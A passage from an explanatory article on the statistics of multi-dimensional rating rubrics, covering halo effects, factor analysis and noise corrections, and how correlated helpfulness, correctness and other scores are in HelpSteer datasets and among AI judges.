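| Dimension | Between AI judges | Between people | Between AI judges and people |
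|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as the people did, but they agreed much less with the people, so they shared something that the people did not. That could be halo or something else, even a better grasp of grammar, but someone who had only the judges' scores would have taken whatever they shared for quality. The gap between the judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people was smaller for task quality, where raters could check whether an answer met the stated constraints.

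Two copies of one judge are a weak substitute for two different raters. A person and an AI judge make a better pair, and a rater and an independent fact-check are better still. If every available rater might share the same weakness, only an experiment that changes one quality of the answer can tell a shared impression from qualities that really go together.

### What a large first component means

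Many studies of rubrics have only one set of scores per answer and report a *principal component analysis*. This analysis finds the weighted sum of the rubric's scores that varies most from answer to answer, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each of these sums is a component, and its variance is its *eigenvalue*. If a rubric has k scores, each scaled to have variance 1, the eigenvalues add up to k.

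If every pair of columns correlates at r, the share of the first component is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

If four dimensions all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 3.1 and explains 3.1/4, or 77.5%, of the variance. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.3 and explain 7.5% each. The *participation ratio* estimates the effective number of dimensions by dividing the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. Here it is 16/9.88, or about 1.6. It would be 4 if the dimensions were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical.

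The first component accounts for 77.5% of the variance in both invented cases, even though one of them has no halo. Its size shows how closely the columns move together, but not whether halo is the cause. The percentage also depends on the number of columns in the rubric. If every pair of columns correlates at 0.7, two columns give 85% and ten give 73%. Four unrelated columns still give 25%.

*Factor analysis*, by contrast, is meant to explain only what the columns share. It treats each score as a multiple of one or more underlying factors plus a remainder unique to that column. In both cases a single factor would account for 70% of each column, leaving 30% for s + e, the specific quality plus random error. One score per dimension from one rater can't separate these two, so the 30% might be pure noise or a very precise measure of what makes correctness different from clarity.

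### Why one factor is an easy verdict

Researchers who want to know how many factors a table contains usually count the large eigenvalues. An old rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, because a factor ought to explain more than a single column does. But chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. As Braeken and van Assen (2017) explain in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, the eigenvalues of unrelated columns spread over roughly the range

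(1 − √(k/n))² to (1 + √(k/n))²,

where n is the number of answers. Ten unrelated columns and 300 answers give a range from 0.67 to 1.40.

*Parallel analysis* allows for this spread. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size with unrelated columns and records their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The second factor is compared with their second eigenvalues, and so on, until a factor fails the test.

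The method works well in many settings, but it finds too few factors when they are strongly correlated and each has few columns. Rubrics usually have both features. Braeken and van Assen give a formula for the eigenvalues when each factor has J columns, every column correlates with its own factor at a, and the factors correlate with one another at ρ. After the first, each real factor has an eigenvalue of

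1 + (J − 1) × a² − J × ρ × a².

Suppose a rubric asks three questions about correctness and three about clarity, with a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.8. There are two distinct qualities, but the second eigenvalue is only 0.74, so parallel analysis will report one factor. With just one question per dimension, the second eigenvalue is 1 − ρ × a², which is below 1 whenever the correlation is positive. A four-column rubric whose dimensions all correlate about equally will therefore look one-dimensional however accurate the raters are. Braeken and van Assen's own criterion does much better with short, correlated scales, but it also ignores eigenvalues below 1, so it can't detect the separate dimensions in this design either.

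### General and specific factors together

A *bifactor model* combines a general factor, which every question reflects, with a *group factor* for each dimension, which only the questions on that dimension reflect. Distinguishing a group factor from error requires several questions per dimension.

Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, examine two ways to summarise such a model. Explained common variance is the general factor's share of everything that the factors explain:

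ECV = sum of squared general loadings / sum of all squared loadings.

A *loading* is the correlation between a question and a factor. Omega-hierarchical is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor:

ω_H = (sum of general loadings)² / sum of all entries in the correlation table.

ECV and ω_H can differ substantially. If nine questions fall into three equal groups and each question loads 0.5 on both the general factor and its group factor, the general and group factors are equally strong, so ECV is 0.50, but ω_H is 0.64. With eighteen questions in six groups and the same loadings, ECV is still 0.50 and ω_H rises to 0.78. It rises because the general factor affects every question, while each group factor affects only three, so the general factor accounts for more of the variance in the total score as groups are added. A high ω_H therefore justifies using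 the total to measure the general factor, but not discarding the dimensions.

Reise and colleagues also found that ignoring the group factors made little difference when using the general factor to predict something else. In their simulations, the true coefficient was 0.50, and a one-factor model estimated it at 0.45 with the nine questions and 0.47 with the eighteen. This supports using an overall score to predict, say, which product users will keep, but not using it to find out what is wrong with an answer.

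The general factor in a bifactor model of one rater's scores is g + h, so ω_H, like the first component, cannot separate g from h. With three questions on each of four dimensions, it would be 0.94 in both invented cases. A good fit is not much reassurance either. Strauss and Preacher note that bifactor models often fit well and that researchers may report them too often, partly because they analyse clustered data as if it had no clusters. Rubric data are clustered in several ways, since several answers share a prompt, a rater or the model that wrote them.

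### Allowing for noisy scores

Because random error weakens correlations, researchers often apply the *correction for attenuation*, which estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy),

where r_xy is the correlation between two dimensions, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. Reliability here means the share of a score's variance that an independent rating of the same answer would reproduce, so it equals the correlation between two raters on the same dimension. In the strong-halo case the reliability is 0.3.

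The correlation in the numerator, like the reliability in the denominator, has to come from two different raters. In the strong-halo case this gives 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, which is the true correlation between the dimensions. Using the within-rater correlation of 0.7 as the numerator gives 2.33, which is impossible for a correlation. Dividing that 0.7 by the reliability of a repeated rating, 0.8, gives a plausible 0.88, but this describes how the rater scores, not how the qualities go together. Without halo, 0.88 is the correct figure. Even a proper correction is imprecise when the reliabilities are low, because dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies its errors.

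The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* applies the same idea to several questions at once. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use it on the criteria of an AI judge. They divide the average correlation between questions on different criteria by the typical correlation between questions on the same criterion:

HTMT = mean |r| across criteria / √(mean |r| within one × mean |r| within the other).

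The study treats ratios above 0.85 as a sign that two criteria are not distinct. Its "questions" are benchmark prompts, and one judge gives all the scores, so that judge's lasting preference for certain models would raise both the ratio's numerator and its denominator. Using raters in place of questions avoids this problem, as long as the numerator includes only pairs of different raters. The ratio is then 0.88 without halo and 0.67 with strong halo. The underlying dimensions are therefore more distinct in the strong-halo case, even though the raters' forms look the same in both cases.

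Averaging several raters makes a score more reliable. The *Spearman–Brown formula* shows by how much:

reliability of the average of m raters = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater. A reliability of 0.3 rises to 0.56 with three raters and 0.81 with ten. It is natural to expect the correlations between dimensions to fall at the same time, as the private impressions cancel out. The model shows otherwise:

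| Raters averaged | Correlation between dimensions, no halo | Strong halo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Averaging scores across raters removes both halo and random error. Removing halo lowers the correlations between qualities, while removing random error raises them. When halo is strong, the two effects nearly cancel. Without halo, the correlation rises steeply, and a reader who compared it with single-rater figures might wrongly conclude that the panel was more prone to halo. Mukherjee and colleagues encountered a similar problem when comparing AI judges with people. On task quality, the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 with a single person's scores and at 0.52 with the average of three people's.

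### How much a profile is worth

A developer who uses a rubric for diagnosis cares about differences, such as an answer that is clearer than it is correct. When the two scores have equal variances and unrelated errors, the reliability of the difference between them is

((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy).

In the no-halo case, the reliability of the difference between the two scores is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33. Each score is quite reliable, but subtracting one from the other removes the large part they share and leaves mostly noise. This is the main practical problem with highly correlated dimensions, whatever causes the correlation.

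Halo violates the formula's assumption that errors are unrelated, so the formula gives meaningless results. In the model, the difference between two scores from one rater contains only s and e, because g and h cancel. The reliability of that difference is s/(s + e), which is again 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. An impression that adds the same amount to every score therefore does not distort the profile. In the strong-halo case, taking correctness from one rater and clarity from another would lower the reliability to 0.13, because the two raters' impressions would no longer cancel.

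Real halo may be harmful because a rater who relies on an overall opinion may also pay less attention to the evidence on each dimension, which shrinks s. Comparing s across rating procedures would show whether this happens, and s is a better target than the correlation between columns.

A small s can still matter. Although s is only 10% of the variance in both cases, the true gap between two dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.45 points on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of one point. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about one answer in 22 has a true gap of 0.9 points or more. Those could include the fluent but false answers that a developer most wants to catch. One rater measures the gap poorly, but the average of eight raters has a reliability of 0.8.

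### Subtracting the answer's quality

Educational researchers often look for halo with a *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates the quality of each answer, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each dimension on one scale. For two neighbouring scores, x − 1 and x, it assumes that

log(P(x) / P(x − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold for x.

The model gives an expected score for each score a rater assigns. *LLM Judges as Raters* subtracts the expected scores from the actual ones, standardises these residuals, and averages the correlations between one rater's residuals on different dimensions. This average, *residual halo*, improves on raw correlation because the model has already removed general quality.

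Unfortunately, the model has to estimate quality from the same ratings. With only one rater, that person's impression becomes part of the estimate and disappears from the leftovers. Consider a simplified calculation that just subtracts each answer's average over all raters and four dimensions. In the strong-halo case, the correlation between leftovers would be −0.33 with one rater, 0.40 with two and 0.59 with twelve, even though the raters behave identically. Without any halo, it would be −0.20 with two raters, so a correlation of zero would not mean that there was no halo.

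This may partly explain why *LLM Judges as Raters* reports a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 for human raters when the statistical model included only them, but 0.36 to 0.59 for the same people when it also included AI judges. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the set of raters, the rubric and the statistical model all match.

The usual model also assumes a single underlying quality. If grammar and spelling really go together more closely than either does with argument, some of that connection will remain in the leftovers, and the method will count it as halo. Like the subtraction between raters, the method treats an impression that everyone shares as part of the answer's quality.

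### Which answers are in the table

All these figures depend on the sample of answers as well as on the raters. Suppose a developer replaces a mixed sample with answers from one strong model, and the variance of g falls from 0.7 to 0.2 in the no-halo case. The total variance is now 0.5, and the correlation between dimensions drops from 0.7 to 0.4, even though the raters are no more discerning. The same proportional cut in the strong-halo case lowers the correlation only to 0.65, because the raters' impressions still vary as much as before.

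Ceiling effects can also make dimensions look separate. If 90% of answers pass a check for coherence and 50% pass a check for correctness, the correlation between the two checks can't exceed 0.33, even if every incoherent answer is also incorrect, because so few answers fail on coherence. When nearly every answer gets full marks on a dimension, a low correlation is weak evidence that raters judged that dimension separately.

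Filtering by agreement is more likely to mislead, because it looks like good practice. Developers often discard answers on which raters disagree. Some of those disagreements come from carelessness, but others come from differing impressions, and discarding these leaves the answers on which the raters' impressions happened to match. In an extreme version of the strong-halo case, where two raters' impressions match exactly on every remaining answer, the correlation between different dimensions is 0.6 both within and between raters. Subtracting one from the other then gives zero, so the halo goes undetected. Real filters use only the scores, so their effect is milder but in the same direction. They may also remove answers that are good in one way and bad in another, since people find it hardest to agree on these overall.

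The largest distortion comes from averaging over whole systems. Suppose that differences in ability between models account for 0.2 of the variance on each dimension, and that the better models are better at everything. The other 0.8 is variation among each model's own answers, where two dimensions correlate at only 0.2. Across single answers, the correlation is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If a researcher averages 100 answers per model and correlates the averages, it rises to 0.97, because averaging removes almost all the variation within models. The panel study of ten commercial products used one row per product, so its correlations of 0.93 and above do not show how closely the dimensions would agree on a single output.

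Feuer and colleagues studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts on which an AI judge compares models. They used the judges' scores on five criteria to predict the same judges' overall verdicts. A weighted sum of these scores explained between 7% and 70% of the variance in the raw verdicts, depending on the judge. The benchmark usually converts verdicts into Elo ratings, which give each model one number based on its wins and losses. After that conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. The researchers say the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. Averaging across prompts probably contributes too, because one number per model leaves out variation between prompts.

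The right level at which to measure correlation depends on the use. A buyer choosing between products may reasonably look at averages over systems. A reward model compares answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. For training, the relevant correlation is therefore between score differences. It shows how often, and by how much, an answer that beats another on correctness also beats it on clarity. Researchers can calculate this by subtracting one answer's scores from the other's before correlating the rubric dimensions, which also removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty.

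## Do human ratings of AI answers show separate dimensions?

Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two datasets that NVIDIA built for training reward models. In both, raters scored each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is the overall score, so its correlation with each of the other four shows how much that dimension repeats the overall judgment. Correctness repeats nearly all of it, coherence repeats part of it, and complexity and verbosity repeat almost none.

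### The two datasets

For HelpSteer, about 200 people in the United States scored 37,120 answers. One NVIDIA model wrote all of them, four to a prompt. Each answer had one rater, who judged it without comparing it with the other three. Wang and colleagues trained the raters in a course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers.

The answers in HelpSteer2 come from NVIDIA models of several sizes and generations, Mistral's Mixtral model and human writers, and the two answers to a prompt always have different sources. About 1,000 people rated the answers, with at least three raters for each, so Wang and colleagues could measure how well raters agreed. They used a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements much more than small ones. It is 1 when two raters always give the same score and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

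| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement early in HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement in the final HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

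For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues also predicted helpfulness from the other four scores together. The four scores explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, which the researchers describe as a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful. But correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three scores add almost nothing to the prediction. The remaining 27% could be noise or qualities that the form doesn't name, and with one rater per answer there is no way to tell which.

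### Two names for one score

In HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, at least four in five answers have the same score for both. The correlation, means and standard deviations of the released scores imply that the average squared gap between the two is about 0.19. Scores are whole numbers, so any gap is at least one point, and at most 19% of answers can have one. Fewer than one in twenty can differ by two points or more. The same calculation for HelpSteer gives at least 71% with identical scores.

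Some of the overlap between correctness and helpfulness scores comes from the rating guidelines, because a rater could follow both definitions carefully and still give an answer the same score on each. Correctness includes completeness, and a 4 on helpfulness goes to an answer "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request. A 0 on correctness can mean that the answer is irrelevant to the prompt, and a 0 on helpfulness means that it missed the essence of what the user wanted.

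The worked examples for raters show the same pattern. Across the seven scored answers printed in the two papers, helpfulness and correctness never differ by more than one point. Coherence can differ from both by more. In one HelpSteer example, the task is to summarise a paragraph about blue light in two sentences, but the answer just copies the paragraph's first sentence. The answer gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence.

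Prompt difficulty is a less likely explanation. If every answer to some hard prompts were both wrong and unhelpful, the two columns would correlate even if raters distinguished them well among answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models pick good answers from a pool that spans many prompts, measured how much of the variation in helpfulness lies between prompts. The share was about a quarter in HelpSteer but close to zero in HelpSteer2, where nearly all the variation is between two answers to the same prompt, the comparison that a reward model has to learn.

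The same study also checks whether helpfulness works as the overall verdict, using HelpSteer2's direct preferences between the two answers to a prompt. Among 6,667 pairs in which raters preferred one answer, that answer had the higher helpfulness score in 5,494 and the lower one in only 121. The rest were tied on helpfulness.

### Correcting for noise

Two scores can correlate at 0.943 and still measure slightly different things, if what separates them is real and not just rating error. The correction for attenuation tests this. Weighted kappa is close to the correlation between two raters when both use the scale in the same way, so it can stand in for the reliability of one rater. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average over three:

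helpfulness: 3 × 0.791 / (1 + 2 × 0.791) = 0.919

correctness: 3 × 0.793 / (1 + 2 × 0.793) = 0.920

The correlation without the noise would be

0.943 / √(0.919 × 0.920) = 1.03,

and the reliability of the difference between the two scores would be

(0.9196 − 0.943) / (1 − 0.943) = −0.41.

Neither result is possible, since a correlation can't exceed 1 and a reliability can't be negative. The correlation is so close to 1 that small errors in the kappas could explain the excess. HelpSteer2 gives no sign that raters can reliably tell an answer that is more helpful than correct from one that is more correct than helpful.

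The impossible values also mean that the helpfulness and correctness scores, which the same three people gave, share some of their errors. If the errors were unrelated, the scores' reliabilities would limit their correlation to about 0.92, but the actual correlation is higher.

How much reappears depends on how reliable the ratings are, and 0.79 is a generous figure for a single rater. HelpSteer2 had up to five raters per answer and kept the three who agreed best. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of one helpfulness rating in three ways. They got 0.78 from the three raters who were kept, 0.62 by comparing one rater with the others, and 0.48 from all the raters. Their figure for the average of three is 0.73. They give no figures for correctness, but its kappa is so close to that of helpfulness that it is reasonable to use the same values for both:

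| Reliability of the three-rater average | Corrected correlation | Smallest share of the error that both scores must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (from the kappas) | 1.03 | 29% |
| 0.83 (from 0.62 for one rater) | 1.14 | 66% |
| 0.73 (from all raters) | 1.29 | 79% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. With a reliability of 0.73, real differences between answers can contribute at most 0.73 to the correlation of 0.943. The other 0.213 must come from the 0.27 of each score's variance that is error, and 0.213 is 79% of 0.27. The lower rows probably overstate this percentage, because the published correlation describes the released scores, which leave out the dissenting raters and so contain less error than scores from three randomly chosen raters would.

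In HelpSteer2, answers that divided raters over helpfulness evidently divided them over correctness too, which is a second sign of shared error. In the final filtering step, Wang and colleagues dropped prompts where raters' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, regardless of agreement on other dimensions. Agreement on helpfulness naturally rose, from 0.706 to 0.791, but agreement on correctness rose almost as much, from 0.715 to 0.793. Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01 each.

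This kind of shared error is consistent with halo, but it could also have other causes. Even without a general impression, a rater who overlooks a false date will score both correctness and helpfulness too high, because an answer that seems correct also seems more useful. Differences in how raters understand the words could have a similar effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings often fail to reflect stable preferences. They point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the third rater also considers an answer without instructions incomplete, their helpfulness and completeness scores will both differ from other raters' in the same direction.

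The correlation between helpfulness and correctness could have risen from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 without any change in how people judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly all answers are coherent. But HelpSteer's scores come from one rater and HelpSteer2's from an average of three, and averaging removes noise that lowers a correlation. If helpfulness and correctness measured exactly the same quality, then with a kappa of 0.79 and a three-rater correlation of 0.943, one HelpSteer2 rater's two scores would correlate at about 0.85, the same as for HelpSteer's single raters. The match is partly luck, since the answers and raters were different.

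Comparing scores from different raters would show how much of the overlap between helpfulness and correctness comes from the answers themselves. If one person's helpfulness scores correlate with another person's correctness scores at 0.79, as strongly as two people's helpfulness scores correlate with each other, then correctness measures nothing separate from helpfulness in this dataset. Under the variance model, the published kappas imply a correlation between 0.74 and 0.79, so at most about 5% of the variance in one rater's score could be specific to correctness.

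### What the other three scores add

The same test gives quite different results for the rest of the form:

| Dimension | Three-rater reliability | Corrected correlation with helpfulness | Reliability of the difference from helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Complexity | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Verbosity | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

With perfect measurement, coherence would correlate with helpfulness at only about 0.62. The gap between the two scores, once they are on a common scale, is also fairly reliable (0.61), so a developer who used it to find answers that read much better than they serve the user would be detecting a real difference. If raters' errors in the two scores are shared here too, the true correlation is somewhat lower than 0.62 and the true reliability somewhat higher than 0.61, so halo would strengthen the case for coherence as a separate dimension.

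Lower reliabilities weaken that case but don't overturn it. Using Poolwise's reliability of 0.73 for helpfulness and leaving coherence unchanged gives a corrected correlation of 0.70 and a reliability of 0.42 for the difference between the scores. Coherence ratings are probably also less reliable than they look, because the filters kept the raters who agreed. If the reliability of a single coherence rating fell from 0.78 to 0.48, the same proportional drop as for helpfulness, the corrected correlation would be 0.81 and the reliability of the difference would be 0.25. The difference would then be of little use for judging a single answer, though it could still help in comparing models over many answers.

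Ceiling effects are a bigger worry. Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4 and vary only half as much as helpfulness scores. Most answers get full marks for coherence regardless of how helpful they are, which limits how strongly the two scores can correlate. The correlation was 0.635 in HelpSteer, where coherence averaged 3.30, and 0.498 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's raters had fewer incoherent answers to judge, so the lower correlation doesn't mean they were better at keeping the qualities apart. A sample with more muddled writing might well raise the correlation.

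Ratings of complexity and verbosity are the clearest evidence against total collapse. Two raters agree moderately well about how wordy an answer is, and this shared judgment is almost unrelated to how helpful they find it. Raters who filled in the whole form from one impression could not produce that pattern.

Verbosity is a weaker test of halo than it seems, however, because neither end of its scale is better. Raters who think an answer is good have a reason to raise its scores for correctness and coherence, but no reason to move its verbosity score in either direction. Thorndike's officers had no such item on their forms. The verbosity ratings show that raters can describe an answer without grading it, but not whether they can grade two desirable qualities separately.

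A correlation can also be near zero when two variables have a strong relationship that isn't a straight line. If users like answers of medium length, helpfulness will rise with length and then fall, and the two trends can cancel out in the correlation. HelpSteer2's answers average 1,493 characters, three times the length of HelpSteer's, and the average verbosity score rose from 1.53 to the midpoint of the scale. Extra words often made an answer more complete in HelpSteer, but in HelpSteer2 they are as likely to be padding. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, from 0.256 to 0.060, as a sign that verbosity influenced raters less, but the change in the answers could also have caused it.

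These correlations are all with helpfulness, so they can't show whether complexity and verbosity are distinct. Long answers tend to use more technical vocabulary, so a rater might confuse verbosity with complexity.

### Does a correctness score follow the facts?

Agreement between raters can't show that they are judging the right thing. HelpSteer2's guidelines acknowledge this problem by having raters report their confidence in each correctness score, with "not confident" reserved for answers whose key claims they can't verify. A rater who can't verify those claims has to base the score on something else, plausibly the answer's tone.

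For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking and two colleagues prompted language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in each. A model may make a different number of mistakes when it writes assertively, so the researchers also annotated a sample themselves. They found that crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the wording was assertive, which made those answers seem more factual than they were.

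Subtraction between raters can't detect this kind of shared impression, and any mistake the raters share counts as agreement in the kappa of 0.793. The experiment fits the salient-dimension account of halo at least as well as the general-impression account, because the researchers manipulated one feature of the writing. It can't show how large the effect is in HelpSteer2, whose raters were trained and answered different questions. But it is a reason to treat the high reliability of the correctness ratings as an upper limit on how well people judge facts.

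### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Helpfulness and correctness nearly always go together in an answer, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, clear and complete instructions are the most helpful reply in the narrow sense and also the most harmful, while a refusal is harmless but not helpful at all.

Developers of safety datasets therefore tend to ask about helpfulness and harmfulness separately. For its 2022 data, the AI company Anthropic had people choose the more helpful of two replies in ordinary conversations and the more harmful of two replies in conversations where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Because the two questions apply to different conversations, the data can't show how one person's judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness are related for the same reply. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, includes both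 judgements on the same pair of answers, so it can record that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer.

Raters who consistently prefer one answer for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness must be using at least two standards. Positive halo pushes all the desirable scores in the same direction, and random noise only pulls a correlation towards zero, so neither can make two desirable qualities correlate negatively.

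But the direction of the relationship depends on the prompts. HelpSteer2's guidelines include an example answer that tells someone with eczema that their body and soul may be tainted and that they need spiritual guidance. The answer fails the pass-or-fail safety question and gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness. Harmful answers to everyday medical questions are usually bad in other ways too. A dataset that mixes everyday questions with dangerous requests could therefore show a correlation near zero even though helpfulness and safety are strongly related within each group, positively for everyday questions and negatively for dangerous requests.

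Ratings of harm are also noisy. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings of differently worded versions of the same request. About 17% of those ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. This inconsistency alone could explain a weak correlation between harmlessness and anything else, which is another reason to trust a clearly negative correlation more.

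### Are people more prone to halo than an AI reviewer?

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the structure of human and AI ratings of comments that language models had written on computer science assignments. Three researchers scored 200 comments on 16 dimensions, covering the quality of the content, the kind of guidance given and three types of factual error. The team then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 100 of the human-scored comments and used it to score 2,000 comments on the same dimensions.

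Several of the human scores correlated positively, while most pairs of the AI reviewer's scores had correlations near zero. The human ratings had four factors by the Kaiser criterion, and the AI ratings had six. Human scores for guidance on a student's working process and on self-regulation grouped with scores for other teaching qualities, while the AI reviewer's scores for these two were more separate. Qian and colleagues link the human pattern to the halo effect. They consider the AI pattern an advantage for screening, since a comment is less likely to score well on accuracy just because it is fluent and encouraging.

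The ratings don't support that contrast very well, mainly because so many of the AI reviewer's scores were identical. Scores that hardly vary can't correlate much, whoever gives them. Comments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.38 out of 100 for content quality, which is based on six scores from 0 to 2. For the average to be that high, at least 92% of the comments must have received full marks on all six. Even the lowest-scoring model's comments averaged 91.

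The texts also differed, since the people scored comments from eight models on synthetic assignments, while the AI reviewer scored comments from ten models on real and synthetic ones. A fair comparison would have both score the same comments. It would also need two people to score each comment, to separate halo from qualities that really go together. Here, the three researchers scored 16 comments in a joint calibration round and then divided the rest among themselves, so only one person scored each of those.

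Even on their own, the human ratings show more than one general impression, because the 16 dimensions formed four or five factors. The researchers' scores for misreading the student's work and for getting facts wrong formed one factor, and their scores for an encouraging tone and for naming strengths formed another. Error labels from another AI model may explain some of that separation, since the researchers could consult them when they judged factual mistakes. The researchers were also specialists in educational feedback who had discussed the rubric together, so crowdworkers might not separate the dimensions as well.

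### Seven dimensions of truthfulness

*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) reports how 200 crowdworkers judged 180 statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The statements came from American and Australian politicians and social media posts, not from AI, but the task resembles checking an AI answer. Ten people judged each statement. They first searched the web for evidence and scored the statement's overall truthfulness. Then they scored its correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness and informativeness, as well as the speaker's trustworthiness.

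All the dimensions were positively correlated, but to varying degrees. For the American statements, average correctness correlated with average overall truthfulness at 0.86. Soprano and colleagues report the other correlations as Kendall's tau, a rank-based measure that usually gives lower values. On that measure, 0.86 would be roughly 0.66. Overall truthfulness had a tau of 0.60 with the speaker's trustworthiness, 0.53 with completeness, 0.43 with precision and 0.30 with comprehensibility. They conclude that each dimension measures a different aspect of truthfulness.

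The uneven correlations give their conclusion some support. Thorndike suspected a halo effect because the correlations in his officers' ratings were too even. If the crowd had merely repeated its first answer, comprehensibility would have correlated with truthfulness as closely as correctness did. The raters seem to have recognised that a false statement can be easy to understand.

However, the raters agreed so little that their scores are weak evidence. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 across the dimensions. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of ten raters has a reliability of at most 0.47. Two such averages with unrelated errors could not correlate above 0.47, yet correctness and overall truthfulness correlated at 0.86. At least 0.39 of that correlation, or nearly half, must therefore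 come from the same ten people rating both dimensions. The cause could be a halo effect or differences in leniency, since some people may agree with almost any statement. The noise also makes the weaker correlations poor evidence that the dimensions are independent.

The order of the form may have contributed, because people chose the overall score before rating the seven dimensions. They spent 85 seconds on average on the overall score, including the time to find a source. The reported times for the dimensions rise steadily down the form, from 3 seconds for correctness to 9.4 for informativeness. These times look cumulative, which would mean people spent little more than a second on each dimension. Soprano and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the dimensions while working out the overall score. But people could also answer that quickly by basing all seven ratings only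 on the overall score they had just given.

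## Do the scores that AI judges give on different dimensions move together?

The scores usually move together, but published correlations range from about zero to above 0.93. Part of that spread comes from considerable differences between judges. The rest depends on whether a study correlates each model's average scores or the scores of individual texts, how much the texts vary in quality, and which criteria the rubric uses.

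### Near-identical criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues report the highest correlations. On the 500-prompt benchmark Arena-Hard Auto, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over four judges. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge compared a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse". It then considered how much each criterion should count for that task and gave an overall verdict, all in a single reply.

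With criteria this similar, one would expect the verdict to follow from them. Often it didn't. Even when the researchers replaced the weighted sum of the five scores with a formula that allowed for curves and for interactions between criteria, this much of the variance in the verdicts stayed unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
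| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The two results can both be true because one concerns how the criteria correlate with one another and the other concerns how well they explain the verdict. If a judge gave each answer the same score on all five criteria and then tossed a coin for the verdict, its criteria would correlate perfectly but explain none of the verdict.

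The results probably also describe different data. The verdict analysis uses single judgements. Feuer and colleagues do not say whether the 0.93 is a correlation over single judgements or over models, but it is probably over models, because they treat the prompts as test questions and the models as test-takers when they calculate how consistent and how distinct the criteria are.

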